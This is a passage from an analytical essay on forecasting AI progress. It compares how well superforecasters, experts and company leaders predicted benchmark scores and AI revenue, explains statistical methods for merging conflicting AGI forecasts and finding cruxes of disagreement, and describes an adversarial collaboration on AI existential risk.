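| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 = human expert) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
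| Americans who call technology the top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

These volunteers were probably more bullish about near-term AI than almost anyone, and they still predicted only half the actual revenue. The starting figure was a few months out of date, which explains only part of the error. Many expected revenue to double or triple in a year, but it grew nearly fivefold. Even tripling from the true starting point of $6.4 billion would have given only $19.2 billion.

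LEAP's larger panel did worse. In late 2025, its median expert expected the best score on a set of hard programming problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* notes that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% just after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that this meant solving five of the 15 problems, and that earlier models had between them already solved three. So the jump was less dramatic than it looks, but the panel had expected it to take until the end of 2030.

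Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, LEAP's members also forecast the longest 80% time horizon, as measured by METR, that any model would reach by the end of the year. The longest was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that on 8 May, before the survey closed, METR estimated a new Anthropic model's horizon at 3 hours 6 minutes, which was already above the public's median and close to the other two.

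The experts seem to have gone wrong by extrapolating the long-run trend, in which the horizon doubles every seven months. At that rate, it would grow from 1.5 hours in April to about 3.4 hours by the end of December, which almost exactly matches the experts' median forecast. Doubling every four months, which is closer to the recent trend, would bring it to 6.4 hours. Todd, who was also on the panel, forecast six hours, and blames some earlier misses on placing forecasts halfway between the old and new trends.

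### Todd's scoring by group

In October 2026 Todd compared several groups' forecasts for the previous 18 months. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had underestimated it by less, and company leaders had slightly overestimated it. Todd thinks it would have been fairly accurate to expect whatever the leaders promised within six months to arrive in six to 18 months.

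Forecasters made their largest errors about mathematics. The AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an unsolved problem comparable to the Millennium Prize problems. OpenAI published its model's solution to a problem of that kind in September 2026. Todd had given this only a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027.

Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to be earning at a combined rate of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion by July. Even *AI 2027*, which has mostly predicted events too early, underestimated revenue. It predicted that the largest AI company would be earning at a rate of $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was at about $65 billion.

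Todd chose which forecasts to compare rather than counting them systematically, and the conclusion fits Todd's 2025 argument that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility. But superforecasters also underestimated progress on AI benchmarks in the tournament, Steinhardt's contest and LEAP's own scoring.

### Predictions that came too early

In the late 1950s Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, and his colleague Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took almost forty. In 1965 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do.

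In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive and found that over a third gave a date 15 to 25 years away. This suggests that people choose a date soon enough to be interesting but too distant for them to be proved wrong any time soon. The paper's other well-known finding, that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's, came from a spreadsheet error, which Armstrong and Sotala later acknowledged.

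Several XPT teams cited this history, including failed predictions by Ray Kurzweil, as a reason to expect AGI late. Past failures are a fair reason to distrust confident dates, but they were a poor guide to what AI would do over the next three years.

Recent public predictions have often failed too. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five by September 2026 and counted one success, the Olympiad gold medal. The four failures were:

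- Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, expected AI to make radiologists obsolete by 2021.
- Dario Amodei said in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months.
- Elon Musk expected AI to be smarter than any single human by the end of 2025.
- Sam Altman of OpenAI expected AI agents to join the workforce in 2025.

Five claims is a tiny sample, and the site picks the most attention-grabbing ones. In *2025 in ai predictions*, jessicata reviewed a longer list and also found that most predictions about 2025 overestimated AI, but warns that people who expect little to happen soon rarely publish that prediction. That bias must affect the older collections too.

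Counting hits and misses also ignores how far off each miss was. Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that an OpenAI model would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025, and jessicata marked the prediction false. OpenAI published its model's solution nine months after the deadline. The researchers' median date for much the same event was 28 years too late, but it won't be counted as a miss because the event happened before that date. Company leaders can therefore do very badly on a count of hits and misses but fairly well in Todd's comparison.

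Three of the four failed forecasts are about work, and only Musk's is purely about capability. AI learned to write code, but employers didn't give it the jobs by the predicted dates.

### Who takes part, and what they gain

Company leaders have reasons to exaggerate, but they also see new models before the public does. Their recent record suggests that their forecasts have been too early by months on capability and by much more on adoption.

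Superforecasters earned the title mostly on questions about politics and economics, where little usually changes in the short run. A habit of expecting little change would help them on those questions and produce the misses they made on AI. Their reputation for accuracy gives them a good incentive to forecast well, but Good Judgment, the company that sells their forecasts, has an interest in how people judge them.

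In early 2026 LEAP asked superforecasters, experts and the public when AI would beat superforecasters on ForecastBench, a test of forecasting skill. Their median answers were 2028, 2030 and 2033 respectively, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. Good Judgment objects that the test compares AI with a human score from 2024 and favours data-rich questions, such as those about weather and sports. These objections are sensible, though the company has an interest in the result. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that by July the Forecasting Research Institute had announced that AI had probably drawn level with skilled human forecasters on the test. That falls short of beating them, but all three groups' forecasts may again prove too late.

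The AI Digest's volunteers came mainly through its newsletter and its posts on X, and three-quarters of them thought high-level machine intelligence had more than a 10% chance of leading to something like human extinction. So their shared date of 2030 partly reflects who reads the AI Digest. Their benchmark forecasts are more impressive, because agreement within the group can't make those forecasts accurate.

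### Whether a good short record carries over

No one has scored AI researchers' forecasts over more than about seven years. In 2016, researchers forecast when AI would manage a list of narrow tasks. Levermore (2023) judged that they had expected nine of these by early 2023 and that ten had happened. Their forecasts would have been less accurate if every date had been 50% further away or 50% closer. Their Brier score, which averages the squared gap between the stated probability and what happened, was 0.21. Zero is perfect, and answering 50% to everything scores 0.25. So the researchers had the overall pace about right but were only slightly better than chance at predicting which tasks AI would manage by then.

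Nothing comparable exists for forecasts over decades. In the XPT, people who were accurate on the short-range questions did not lean toward any particular view of long-range risks. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 were about as accurate in their forecasts for 2025 as people who expected it later.

Epoch AI has a good explanation for the second result. A forecaster can expect benchmark scores to rise quickly and still expect AGI to take decades, because benchmarks may be a poor guide to the rest of human work. Epoch identifies how good a guide they are as a crucial disagreement between Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil. When scores rise quickly, both men are right about the scores, so the rise gives no reason to prefer either's date for AGI.

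Waiting for 2030 will help less than one might hope. The superforecasters gave AGI a 1% chance by then and the AI experts 9%. If AGI arrives, the experts will have given the outcome nine times as much probability. If it doesn't, the superforecasters will have given 99% to the experts' 91%, which is almost no evidence either way. An early arrival can discredit a late forecast within a few years, whereas early forecasts that leave plenty of probability for later lose credit only slowly. (Simon's did not leave any.)

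AI forecasting systems may make the question easier to study because they can answer thousands of questions of different kinds. But Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that researchers still need to learn how these systems' accuracy declines on unfamiliar types of question.

### From benchmarks to the economy

Being good at predicting benchmarks has not made forecasters good at predicting AI's effects. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, scored 69 of the forecasts that Open Philanthropy commissioned from Metaculus in 2019. The forecasters underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. Their forecasts of economic measures, such as the market value of technology companies, were also a little too high, though that could be chance. These errors cancelled out, so the forecasts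 showed no bias overall.

Prieto is wary of the obvious conclusion that AI improves quickly on tests but has little effect on the world. Some of the other measures had little to do with AI. The computing questions, for example, were partly about supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations. Nearly all the questions also closed before ChatGPT had time to have an effect.

Forecasters have since greatly underestimated AI companies' revenue, which measures what customers will pay rather than how well AI does on tests. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. Revenue could grow fivefold in a year without noticeably changing GDP because it started so small. It is too early to judge between Erdil and Besiroglu's forecast of explosive growth and the economists' forecast of an extra percentage point, because the predictions that distinguish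 them concern years when AI is a large part of the economy.

### What revisions should look like

Forecasters' changes of mind are also evidence. A forecaster's probability today should equal the average of the probabilities they might hold later, weighted by how likely each one is. Suppose someone gives AGI by 2035 a 20% chance, but thinks next year's news is 75% likely to raise this to 30% and 25% likely to lower it to 10%. The weighted average is 0.75 × 30% + 0.25 × 10% = 25%, so their forecast should already be 25%.

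The rule is about the average move, so many small moves in one direction can balance a rare large move in the other. It also applies to probabilities, not median dates. A forecaster who gives AGI the same small chance every year will correctly push their median date back by a year for each year that passes without AGI.

In almost every year from 2015 to 2025, Elon Musk expected fully self-driving cars within about a year. With that record, he could have predicted the next delay, and he should have given a much later date from the start.

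It is tempting to accuse AI forecasters of the opposite mistake, since their dates are generally earlier than they were in 2020. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* charts the dates of 15 forecasters and forecasting groups who gave fairly precise estimates, most of them more than once:

| Period | Usual direction | Exceptions and examples |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 to early 2025 | Sooner | Tamay Besiroglu was an exception |
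| During 2025 | Later | Kokotajlo, Lifland, Amodei and Metaculus moved later; only Todd moved sooner |
| January to April 2026 | Sooner | Everyone who made a revision |

In early 2025, a forecaster who had noticed the first run of revisions and brought their date forward by a few years, to get ahead of the next one, would have spent the rest of the year making it later again. Such changes of direction are to be expected if forecasters are responding to news, but they were all reading the same news, so 15 forecasters provide closer to three independent observations than 30. More revisions followed in November, when METR's report on Anthropic differed from what the AI Futures Project's model had predicted, and the project moved its forecasts towards 2027.

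The charge applies much better to superforecasters' benchmark forecasts. As a group, they were too low in both years of Steinhardt's contest, in the XPT, and on LEAP's time-horizon question. By now they can predict the direction of the next correction, so they should make it in advance. They may have begun to do so, since between summer 2025 and spring 2026 superforecasters on LEAP raised their average rating of AI's impact by 2040 by 0.39 levels on Nate Silver's scale, about twice as much as the experts did. But they should limit the correction, because the AI Digest's volunteers overshot on the software benchmark.

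### Speed and the late tail

The superforecasters' AGI forecasts have also moved, but mostly at the near end. This table compares the XPT with LEAP's survey of spring 2026, using LEAP's overall chances rather than its conditional ones:

| | By 2050, asked in 2022 | By 2050, asked in 2026 | By 2100, asked in 2022 | By 2100, asked in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 20.5% | Just over 40% | 75% | 80% |
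| Experts | 45.5% | 40% | 85% | 80% |

The two surveys used different definitions of AGI and mostly different respondents, so five-point differences between them aren't meaningful. But the probability superforecasters gave to AGI by 2050 roughly doubled, bringing them level with the experts. Their probability that AGI won't arrive this century fell only from 25% to 20%.

That can be a reasonable response to the evidence, because people have more than one reason for expecting AGI late. Suppose a forecaster in 2022 saw a 25% chance that AGI would arrive after 2100 or never. This combined a 15% chance that AI would improve slowly at everything with a 10% chance that it would soon excel at tests but lack something that takes a century to find, such as the ability to learn a job by doing it. Suppose also that the benchmark results since then were five times as likely in the second scenario, or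 if AGI arrives this century, as in the slow scenario.

The 15 points shrink to 3, while the other 10 and the 75 for this century stay the same. The chance of a late arrival is now (3 + 10) / (75 + 3 + 10), or about 15%. In this invented example, most of that chance comes from the 10 points. Even if further benchmark results ruled out the slow world completely, the chance of a late arrival would still be 10 / 85, or about 12%.

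## Ways of merging forecasts into one

Track records aren't enough to decide whose long-range forecast to trust, so anyone planning around transformative AI needs a way to combine conflicting forecasts. The choice of method can shift the combined forecast by decades when the individual forecasts are a century apart, though it hardly matters when they are close together.

Consider two invented forecasters at the end of 2026. N (for "near") expects AI to speed up its own development, and puts the median date for transformative AI two years away. F (for "far") expects one bottleneck after another, and puts it 124 years away. This table shows their forecasts and four ways of merging them:

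| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N | 80% | 95% | 98% | 2 years away (2028) |
| F | 2% | 15% | 40% | 124 years away (2150) |
| Average of the probabilities | 41% | 55% | 69% | About 2043 |
| Geometric mean of the odds | 22% | 65% | 85% | About 2043 |
| Average of the medians | | | | 63 years away (2089) |
| Geometric mean of the medians | | | | 16 years away (2042) |

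### How the rules work

The simplest rule, linear pooling, averages the probabilities, using weights that add up to 1:

Merged probability = w_N × p_N + w_F × p_F

With equal weights, the chance by 2030 is (80% + 2%) / 2 = 41%.

Another rule works on odds, which are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. N's 80% is odds of 4 to 1, and F's 2% is odds of 1 to 49. The geometric mean of two numbers is the square root of their product:

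Merged odds = √(odds_N × odds_F) = √(4 × 1/49) = 2/7

Odds of 2 to 7 equal a probability of 2/9, or 22%. This is well below 41% because F's odds are further from even than N's, and the rule gives confident forecasts more influence. For 2050, N is more confident, so the merged chance of 65% is above the average.

Both rules must give the same median, which here is about 2043. Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026) prove in *Every pooling rule has its world* that for two equally weighted forecasts, both rules cross 50% where the two forecasts' probabilities add up to 100%. The merged median alone doesn't show that one rule gives twice the chance by 2030 that the other does.

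Quantile averaging merges dates instead of probabilities. For each level of probability, it averages the dates at which the forecasters reach that level. N reaches 50% after 2 years and F after 124, so the merged median is 63 years away, in 2089. Linear pooling already gives a chance of about two-thirds by that date.

The geometric mean of the two waits is √(2 × 124), or about 16 years. The ordinary average counts each extra year equally, while the geometric mean counts each doubling equally. Doublings seem more natural for waits that range from 2 to 124 years, but that is a judgement, and the choice between the two averages moves the median by 47 years.

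### What the forecasters know in common

The right rule for merging forecasts depends on how much information the forecasters share. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, 2015) shows this with a basket that holds one fair coin and one two-headed coin. Someone draws a coin at random, flips it and gets heads. A forecaster who sees this should give a 2/3 chance that the coin is two-headed.

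Suppose two forecasters both say 2/3. If they saw the same flip, the merged forecast should also be 2/3. If they saw different flips of the same coin, the coin has landed heads twice, and the merged forecast should be 4/5. The two forecasts are the same in both cases, so no formula that uses only those numbers can be right in both.

Tammet and colleagues work out when each rule gives exactly the right answer:

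- **Averaging probabilities** is right when each forecast describes a different possible case and only one of the cases applies.
- **Multiplying the odds** is right when both forecasters began at 50% and then saw independent evidence.
- **The geometric mean of the odds** is right when both forecasters are repeating the same evidence. It is also right when their evidence is independent but each of them exaggerates it, for example by reporting odds of 16 to 1 when the evidence justifies 4 to 1.

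They also simulated the cost of using the wrong rule, measured by how much slower a gambler's money grows than that of someone who knows the true probabilities. Falling one bit behind means having half as much money. These are the losses in bits per bet:

| True situation | Average | Geometric mean of odds | Multiplied odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only one of two cases applies | 0 | 0.002 | 0.085 |
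| Independent evidence | 0.089 | 0.070 | 0 |
| Independent but exaggerated evidence | 0.015 | 0 | 0.118 |

In these simulations, confusing the average with the geometric mean lowers the expected log score only slightly, while multiplying odds in the wrong situation lowers it much more. The choice matters more for N and F because they are so far apart. If the right chance by 2030 is 41%, using 22% instead lowers the expected log score by 0.13 bits.

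N and F have read the same papers but disagree about whether AI research can accelerate itself enough to overcome its bottlenecks, and only one of them can be right. This is close to the situation in which averaging is correct. Two forecasters who agree about how AI develops but have contacts at different companies are more like people who saw different coin flips, so a rule based on odds suits them better.

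### Extremizing

Extremizing means pushing a merged probability away from 50%, usually by raising the merged odds to a power greater than 1. People do this because an average of well-calibrated forecasts tends to be too cautious. Each forecaster holds back for lack of information that another has, as in the example with two coin flips.

For two forecasters, squaring the geometric mean of their odds is the same as multiplying the odds together. For N and F, this changes the merged chances from 22%, 65% and 85% to 8%, 77% and 97%. Satopää and colleagues show that the right amount of extremizing depends on how much the forecasters' information overlaps. If they all have the same information, the merged forecast shouldn't be extremized at all. AI forecasters share a lot of their information, so any extremizing should be mild.

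Extremizing also assumes that 50% is the neutral starting point. If the forecasters began at some other probability, both forecasts already include it, and multiplying the odds counts it twice. The correction is to divide by the starting odds once. Here is what N's 80% and F's 2% imply for 2030, if their evidence really is independent:

| Both forecasters started at | Merged chance by 2030 |
|---|---|
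| 50% | 8% |
| 5% | 61% |
| 1% | 89% |

If both started at 1%, F's 2% is weak evidence *for* an early arrival and adds to N's much stronger evidence. The rule of succession gives about a 5% chance of AGI in the next four years, and Davidson's preferred first-year chance gives about 1%. With either starting point, the usual kind of extremizing would push the forecast for 2030 in the wrong direction.

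### Two peaks and an empty middle

A merged median of 2043 sounds like a prediction about the 2040s, but neither forecaster expects much to happen then. This is how the probability divides between periods:

| Period | N | F | Average | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 80% | 2% | 41% | 22% |
| 2031–2050 | 15% | 13% | 14% | 42% |
| 2051–2100 | 3% | 25% | 14% | 20% |
| Later or never | 2% | 60% | 31% | 15% |

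The average has one peak in the next few years, where N expects the event, and another much later, where F does. The late peak is so wide that it looks like a long tail on an ordinary calendar, but measuring the wait in doublings makes it visible. The chance is about 15% for the doubling from 2 to 4 years, averages only 5% per doubling from 4 to 24 years, then rises to 9% per doubling from 24 to 74 years. The median of 2043 falls in the dip between the peaks, so it would be more informative to report the middle half of the merged forecast, which runs from 2028 to after 2150.

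The geometric mean makes 2031–2050 the most likely period, at 42%, even though N and F both give it a low probability, at 15% and 13%. This happens because the merged forecast is pulled toward F's confident "no" for 2030 and then toward N's confident "yes" for 2050.

*Average probabilities, not log odds*, an essay posted online, raises a related objection. Suppose exactly one of three outcomes must happen, and each of three experts gives 50% to a different outcome and 25% to each of the other two. The geometric mean of the odds gives every outcome 32.5%, so the probabilities add up to 97.5% when they should total 100%. For N and F, applying the rule separately to each of the four periods gives a total of only 60%.

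A commenter replied that one can rescale the results to add up to 100%. The essay's author answered that the probability of an event would then depend on which other questions were asked. The standard version of this fix, which takes the geometric mean of the probabilities for each period and rescales, gives a 27% chance by 2030, compared with 22% if 2030 is the only date in question. The arithmetic mean would give the same chance in both cases.

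Quantile averaging can hide disagreement even more. Suppose one forecaster's probabilities form a bell curve centred on 2035 and another's form one centred on 2065, each with a standard deviation of five years. Quantile averaging gives a bell curve centred on 2050 with the same standard deviation. The merged forecast gives 2045–2055 a 68% chance, although each forecaster gives that period only about 2%.

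Averaging the probabilities keeps both peaks, which makes the merged forecast more spread out. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of 50 years of research, gives the formula:

Merged variance = average of the variances + variance of the forecasters' means

Here the variance is 25 + 225 = 250, so the standard deviation is about 16 years. In many applications this extra spread is a drawback, because it makes the average of well-calibrated forecasts less certain than it should be. Some of the research in the review prefers quantile averaging for that reason. *Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions* (2023) notes that recommendations conflict and suggests testing both methods on the problem at hand. Nobody can run that test for transformative AI, and the spread here reflects a real disagreement.

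### Outliers and "never"

The median of a group's probabilities is less sensitive to outliers than the average is. Suppose nine people put the chance of winning a lottery at one in 100 million and a tenth person puts it at one in ten. The average is about 1%, which is absurdly high, while the median is one in 100 million.

But the outlier is sometimes right. Another commenter on *Average probabilities, not log odds* describes ten people who estimate the chance of catching a virus that contains a certain genetic sequence. Nine of them reason from the length of the sequence and say one in 100 million. The tenth looks the sequence up, finds it in every known variant of the virus that causes Covid-19, and says one in ten. The numbers are the same as in the lottery example, but now the median is badly wrong.

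The median is also unstable when a group splits into two camps. If 51 people agree with N and 50 with F, the median chance by 2030 is 80%. If one person switches from N to F, the median drops to 2%, while the average falls by less than one percentage point.

Methods that average dates handle "never" badly. Suppose N gives a 1% chance that transformative AI never arrives and F gives 30%. Averaging the probabilities gives a combined chance of 15.5%, and taking the geometric mean of the odds gives 6%. Quantile averaging gives 30%, because F has no dates beyond the 70% level, and averaging any date with "never" gives "never". An analyst who drops the "never" answers to avoid this problem assumes that transformative AI is certain to arrive.

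It is safer to merge the probabilities for fixed years and leave the rest as "later or never". Merging dates on the assumption that transformative AI eventually arrives also requires adjusting the weights. N thought this assumption 99% likely and F thought it 70% likely, so N's weight should be 99 / (99 + 70), or 59%.

### How the surveys of AI researchers do it

Grace and colleagues use linear pooling, since they average the respondents' gamma curves, and they give the two question formats equal weight.

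Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, used a different rule for their 2019 survey, the one that changed the definition of HLMI. They fitted a gamma curve, which is defined by a shape and a scale, for each of 289 respondents, then built the group's curve from the median shape and the median scale. They preferred this method because earlier research had found it more accurate and less sensitive to outliers. A drawback is that the method can combine one person's shape with another person's scale, giving a curve that nobody proposed.

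The group's forecast was a 50% chance of HLMI by 2060. Zhang and colleagues also tried averaging the probabilities, as Grace and colleagues do, and found a "remarkably close" 50% year. The median-based curve was steeper, so it left less probability for very early and very late dates. Zhang and colleagues warn that the gamma curve, which can't represent "never", probably causes part of this steepness.

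They also applied their rule to the 2016 survey and got 2058, compared with the 2061 that Grace and colleagues report. In these surveys, the merging rule moves the median by only a few years, while changing "tasks" to "occupations" moves it by about 70. The rule probably matters so little because the answers are spread over a wide range instead of forming two clusters. It would matter more for full automation of labor, where Adamczewski found two clusters.

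### Weights and copying

*Forecast combinations* describes the long-standing puzzle that equal weights often beat more sophisticated ones, such as weights that favor better forecasters. The usual explanation is that estimating weights from a short track record adds more error than the better weights remove.

The XPT's four AI questions show how hard it is to set the weights. The experts gave the actual result of each question two to four times as much probability as the superforecasters did. If the questions were independent tests, multiplying these ratios would give the experts 65 times as much weight as the superforecasters, or 98% of the total. But the questions are closer to a single test, and treating them as one gives the experts only about 2.8 times as much weight, or 74% of the total.

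Even perfect predictions of benchmark scores may be of little help in judging whether early or late dates for transformative AI are right. In the AI Digest's survey, forecasters' short-range accuracy was not linked to either earlier or later dates.

Copying distorts equal weights too. If nine other people adopt N's forecast and nobody adopts F's, a simple average gives 73% by 2030 instead of 41%, although nobody has learned anything new. More generally, suppose that n forecasters are equally accurate and that the correlation between any two forecasters' errors is ρ. Their average is then as accurate as that of this many independent forecasters:

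Effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

If forecasters' errors have a correlation of 0.3, 15 forecasters provide about as much information as 2.9 independent ones, and a thousand provide only as much as 3.3. Adding forecasters who think alike soon adds little, so it makes sense to weight separate lines of reasoning instead of individuals. Someone then has to decide which lines are separate, and two analysts could reasonably disagree.

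Incentives also affect how much forecasters copy each other. *Forecast combinations* cites research on winner-take-all contests, where forecasters do best by exaggerating what only they know. This makes the individual forecasts worse but their average better. The XPT's reciprocal scoring encouraged forecasters to play down such knowledge on long-range questions.

### Merging by updating

Equal weights need not stay equal, because events will favour one forecaster over the other. Bayes' rule gives the new weight:

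New weight of N = w_N × L_N / (w_N × L_N + w_F × L_F)

L is the probability that a forecaster gave to what happened. Suppose N and F start with equal weights, and N gave a 20% chance that transformative AI would not arrive by the end of 2030, while F gave 98%. If it has not arrived by then, N's weight falls to 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.98), or 17%. If it has, N's weight rises to 0.80 / (0.80 + 0.02), or 98%.

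The weights can change sooner than that. If transformative AI has not arrived by the end of 2028, N's median date, N's weight falls to about a third.

The forecasters' predictions also change. If 2030 passes without transformative AI, N will give a 75% chance that it arrives by 2050 (15 of the remaining 20 percentage points), and F will give 13%. The merged chance is 24% with the new weights, but it would be 44% if the analyst kept the weights equal.

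Four uneventful years would also move the merged median from 2043 to after 2100, even though neither forecaster had changed their mind. One should expect such a jump from a forecast with two peaks once the early peak has passed.

The geometric mean of the odds is easier to update on some news than a linear pool. Suppose both forecasters agree that a new result is twice as likely if transformative AI arrives by 2030 as if it doesn't. Each doubles their odds, so the merged odds double too, and the weights stay the same. Under linear pooling, the weights have to shift towards N, who considered the result more likely beforehand. But N and F often disagree about what a result means. N may see a record benchmark score as strong evidence that AI will soon do all kinds of work, while F may think it shows very little.

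*Forecast combinations* points out that updating assumes one of the candidates is right. With enough data, nearly all the weight goes to whichever candidate fits best, even if all of them are wrong. If transformative AI arrived in 2045, neither N nor F would have predicted it well, and no weighting of the two would have helped much. Adding a third forecaster whose probabilities centre on the 2040s would reduce this risk.

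### Which rules score best on ordinary questions

In forecasting tournaments, the median and the odds-based rules have mostly done better than the plain average. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) compared ways of merging the first thirty forecasts on each tournament question and found that the median generally beat the average. Keeping only the ten or twenty forecasts that ranked highest on various signs of quality improved the average more often than it improved the median.

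Metaculus data point the same way. On roughly 850 resolved yes-or-no questions, these were the Brier scores, where lower is better:

| | Recent forecasts count more | All forecasts count equally |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.116 | 0.130 |
| Median | 0.121 | 0.134 |
| Average | 0.122 | 0.138 |

Giving more weight to recent forecasts helped more than any change to the rule for combining them. The evidence on extremizing is mixed. Tammet and colleagues cite studies in which it improved tournament scores, but on the Metaculus questions, raising the odds to the power 2.5 barely changed the Brier score and worsened another common measure, the logarithmic score.

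A simulation described in the discussion of *Average probabilities, not log odds* suggests why the odds-based rule does well. In it, experts check on a developing story at different times. Those who check later know more, and their forecasts tend to be closer to 0% or 100%. The odds-based rule gives extreme forecasts more influence, so it favours the better-informed experts without anyone having to identify them.

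That explanation doesn't fit N and F. N is more confident about 2050, and F about 2030, because of their theories, not because either has fresher news. Tournaments also have hundreds of questions, which usually resolve within months or a few years, so analysts can learn how much to extremize and whom to trust. Transformative AI is a single event that may be decades away. Tournament results are a good guide to merging forecasts of next year's benchmark scores, but weak evidence about how to merge N's and F's forecasts.

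### Whether a merged forecast makes sense

One objection to merging is that nobody may have a model that supports the result. N can explain why AI should take off before 2030, and F why it should take a century or more, but neither can explain a 41% chance by 2030 followed by decades in which little is likely to happen. On this view, the merged numbers are just a compromise, and it would be better to work out who is right.

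The best reply is that someone who thinks N's and F's theories equally likely to be true should hold exactly the average forecast. A doctor who thinks a patient equally likely to have a mild illness or a deadly one might give a 50% chance of survival, even though neither illness kills half its victims. This defence doesn't justify the other rules. No mixture of N and F gives 2031–2050 a 42% chance, so anyone who uses the geometric mean of the odds here needs a separate reason to give those years that much probability.

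Even an average can mislead if analysts average each step of an argument instead of its conclusion. Suppose transformative AI by some date requires both that AI automates its own research and that this skill carries over to other work. N gives each step a 90% chance, F gives each 10%, and both treat the steps as independent. N's overall forecast is then 81% and F's is 1%, which average to 41%. But averaging each step first gives 50% for each, and multiplying those gives only 25%. The lower figure ignores that if N is right about one step, N is probably right about the other. Analysts should therefore merge complete forecasts and record the theory behind each one.

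## Finding the assumptions on which forecasters part

Merging forecasts gives a usable number but treats the disagreement between forecasters as noise. Other methods look for the cause of the disagreement, usually by searching for a crux, a question whose answer would change a forecaster's view of the main question.

### What makes a question a crux

Let U be the main event, say transformative AI by 2050. Let C be a possible crux, such as AI making AI research faster and faster by 2030. The law of total probability builds any forecast of U out of three numbers, the chance of C and the chance of U in each case:

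P(U) = P(C) × P(U if C) + P(not C) × P(U if not C)

The invented forecasters N and F gave transformative AI by 2050 a 95% and a 15% chance. Suppose they got there like this:

| | Chance of C | Chance of U if C | Chance of U if not C | Chance of U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N | 95% | 99% | 19% | 95% |
| F | 5% | 91% | 11% | 15% |

F and N disagree mainly about how likely C is, and nearly agree about what it would mean. If F adopted N's probability of C and kept the rest, F's forecast would rise from 15% to 87%. If F instead adopted N's two conditional probabilities, it would rise only to 23%. Learning whether C happened would shrink the gap between their forecasts from 80 points to 8 either way.

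Few real questions work this well, because people often agree about the likely answer and disagree about what it would mean. Suppose both give C the same probability, p. Writing out the formula for each and subtracting gives:

Gap today = p × gap if C + (1 − p) × gap if not C

When two forecasters agree on how likely each answer to a yes-or-no question is, the question can't be expected to narrow the gap between their forecasts, measured in percentage points. If one answer would narrow the gap, the other must widen it, and the expected gap stays the same, or grows if one answer would make the forecasters swap places.

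Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, use two measures of a crux. The first, the value of information, is how much one person expects to learn about U from the answer to C:

VOI = P(C) × D(P(U if C), P(U)) + P(not C) × D(P(U if not C), P(U))

D(q, p) = q × log(q/p) + (1 − q) × log((1 − q)/(1 − p))

D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much a forecaster's expected log score improves by moving from the old probability p to the new one q. Learning whether U itself happens would give the largest possible value, so the study also reports each value as a percentage of that maximum. For example, a forecaster might give U a 20% chance and C a 35% chance, and move U to 28% if C happened and to 15.7% if it didn't. Learning whether C happens would then provide only about 2% of the maximum.

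The second measure, the value of discrimination, is two people's current disagreement minus their expected disagreement once they know the answer to C. It is positive if learning the answer should narrow their disagreement and negative if it should widen it. Since the two people may disagree about how likely C is, the calculation uses the geometric mean of their odds on C.

### The adversarial collaboration

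In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) note that long-range forecasters get feedback slowly and that good short-range proxies are hard to find. A strong crux that resolves within a few years would help with both problems.

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute looked for such cruxes through an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find evidence that would change their minds. The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting a million years. The cruxes they found are therefore about that risk, not about when advanced AI will arrive, though participants also answered some questions about dates.

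The project had 22 participants. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts from the institute's 2022 tournament who had put the risk of extinction below 1%. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew AI well, many of them suggested by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. They argued on a forum and in one-to-one video calls, where each had to summarise the other's view. Participants and staff proposed about 250 possible cruxes. Participants then made ten-minute forecasts on 33 of them and spent about an hour on each of four questions.

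By the end, the median sceptic's forecast had gone from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the median concerned participant's from 25% to 20%. Even these small changes overstate the effect of the arguments, since three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts did so because policymakers were taking AI more seriously that spring, after the release of GPT-4.

One sceptic raised their forecast tenfold, from one in 100 million to one in 10 million, for a reason that did not depend on an opponent's arguments. They saw about a 50% chance that events in the next seven years would change their forecast, almost certainly upwards, and realised that it must already be too low.

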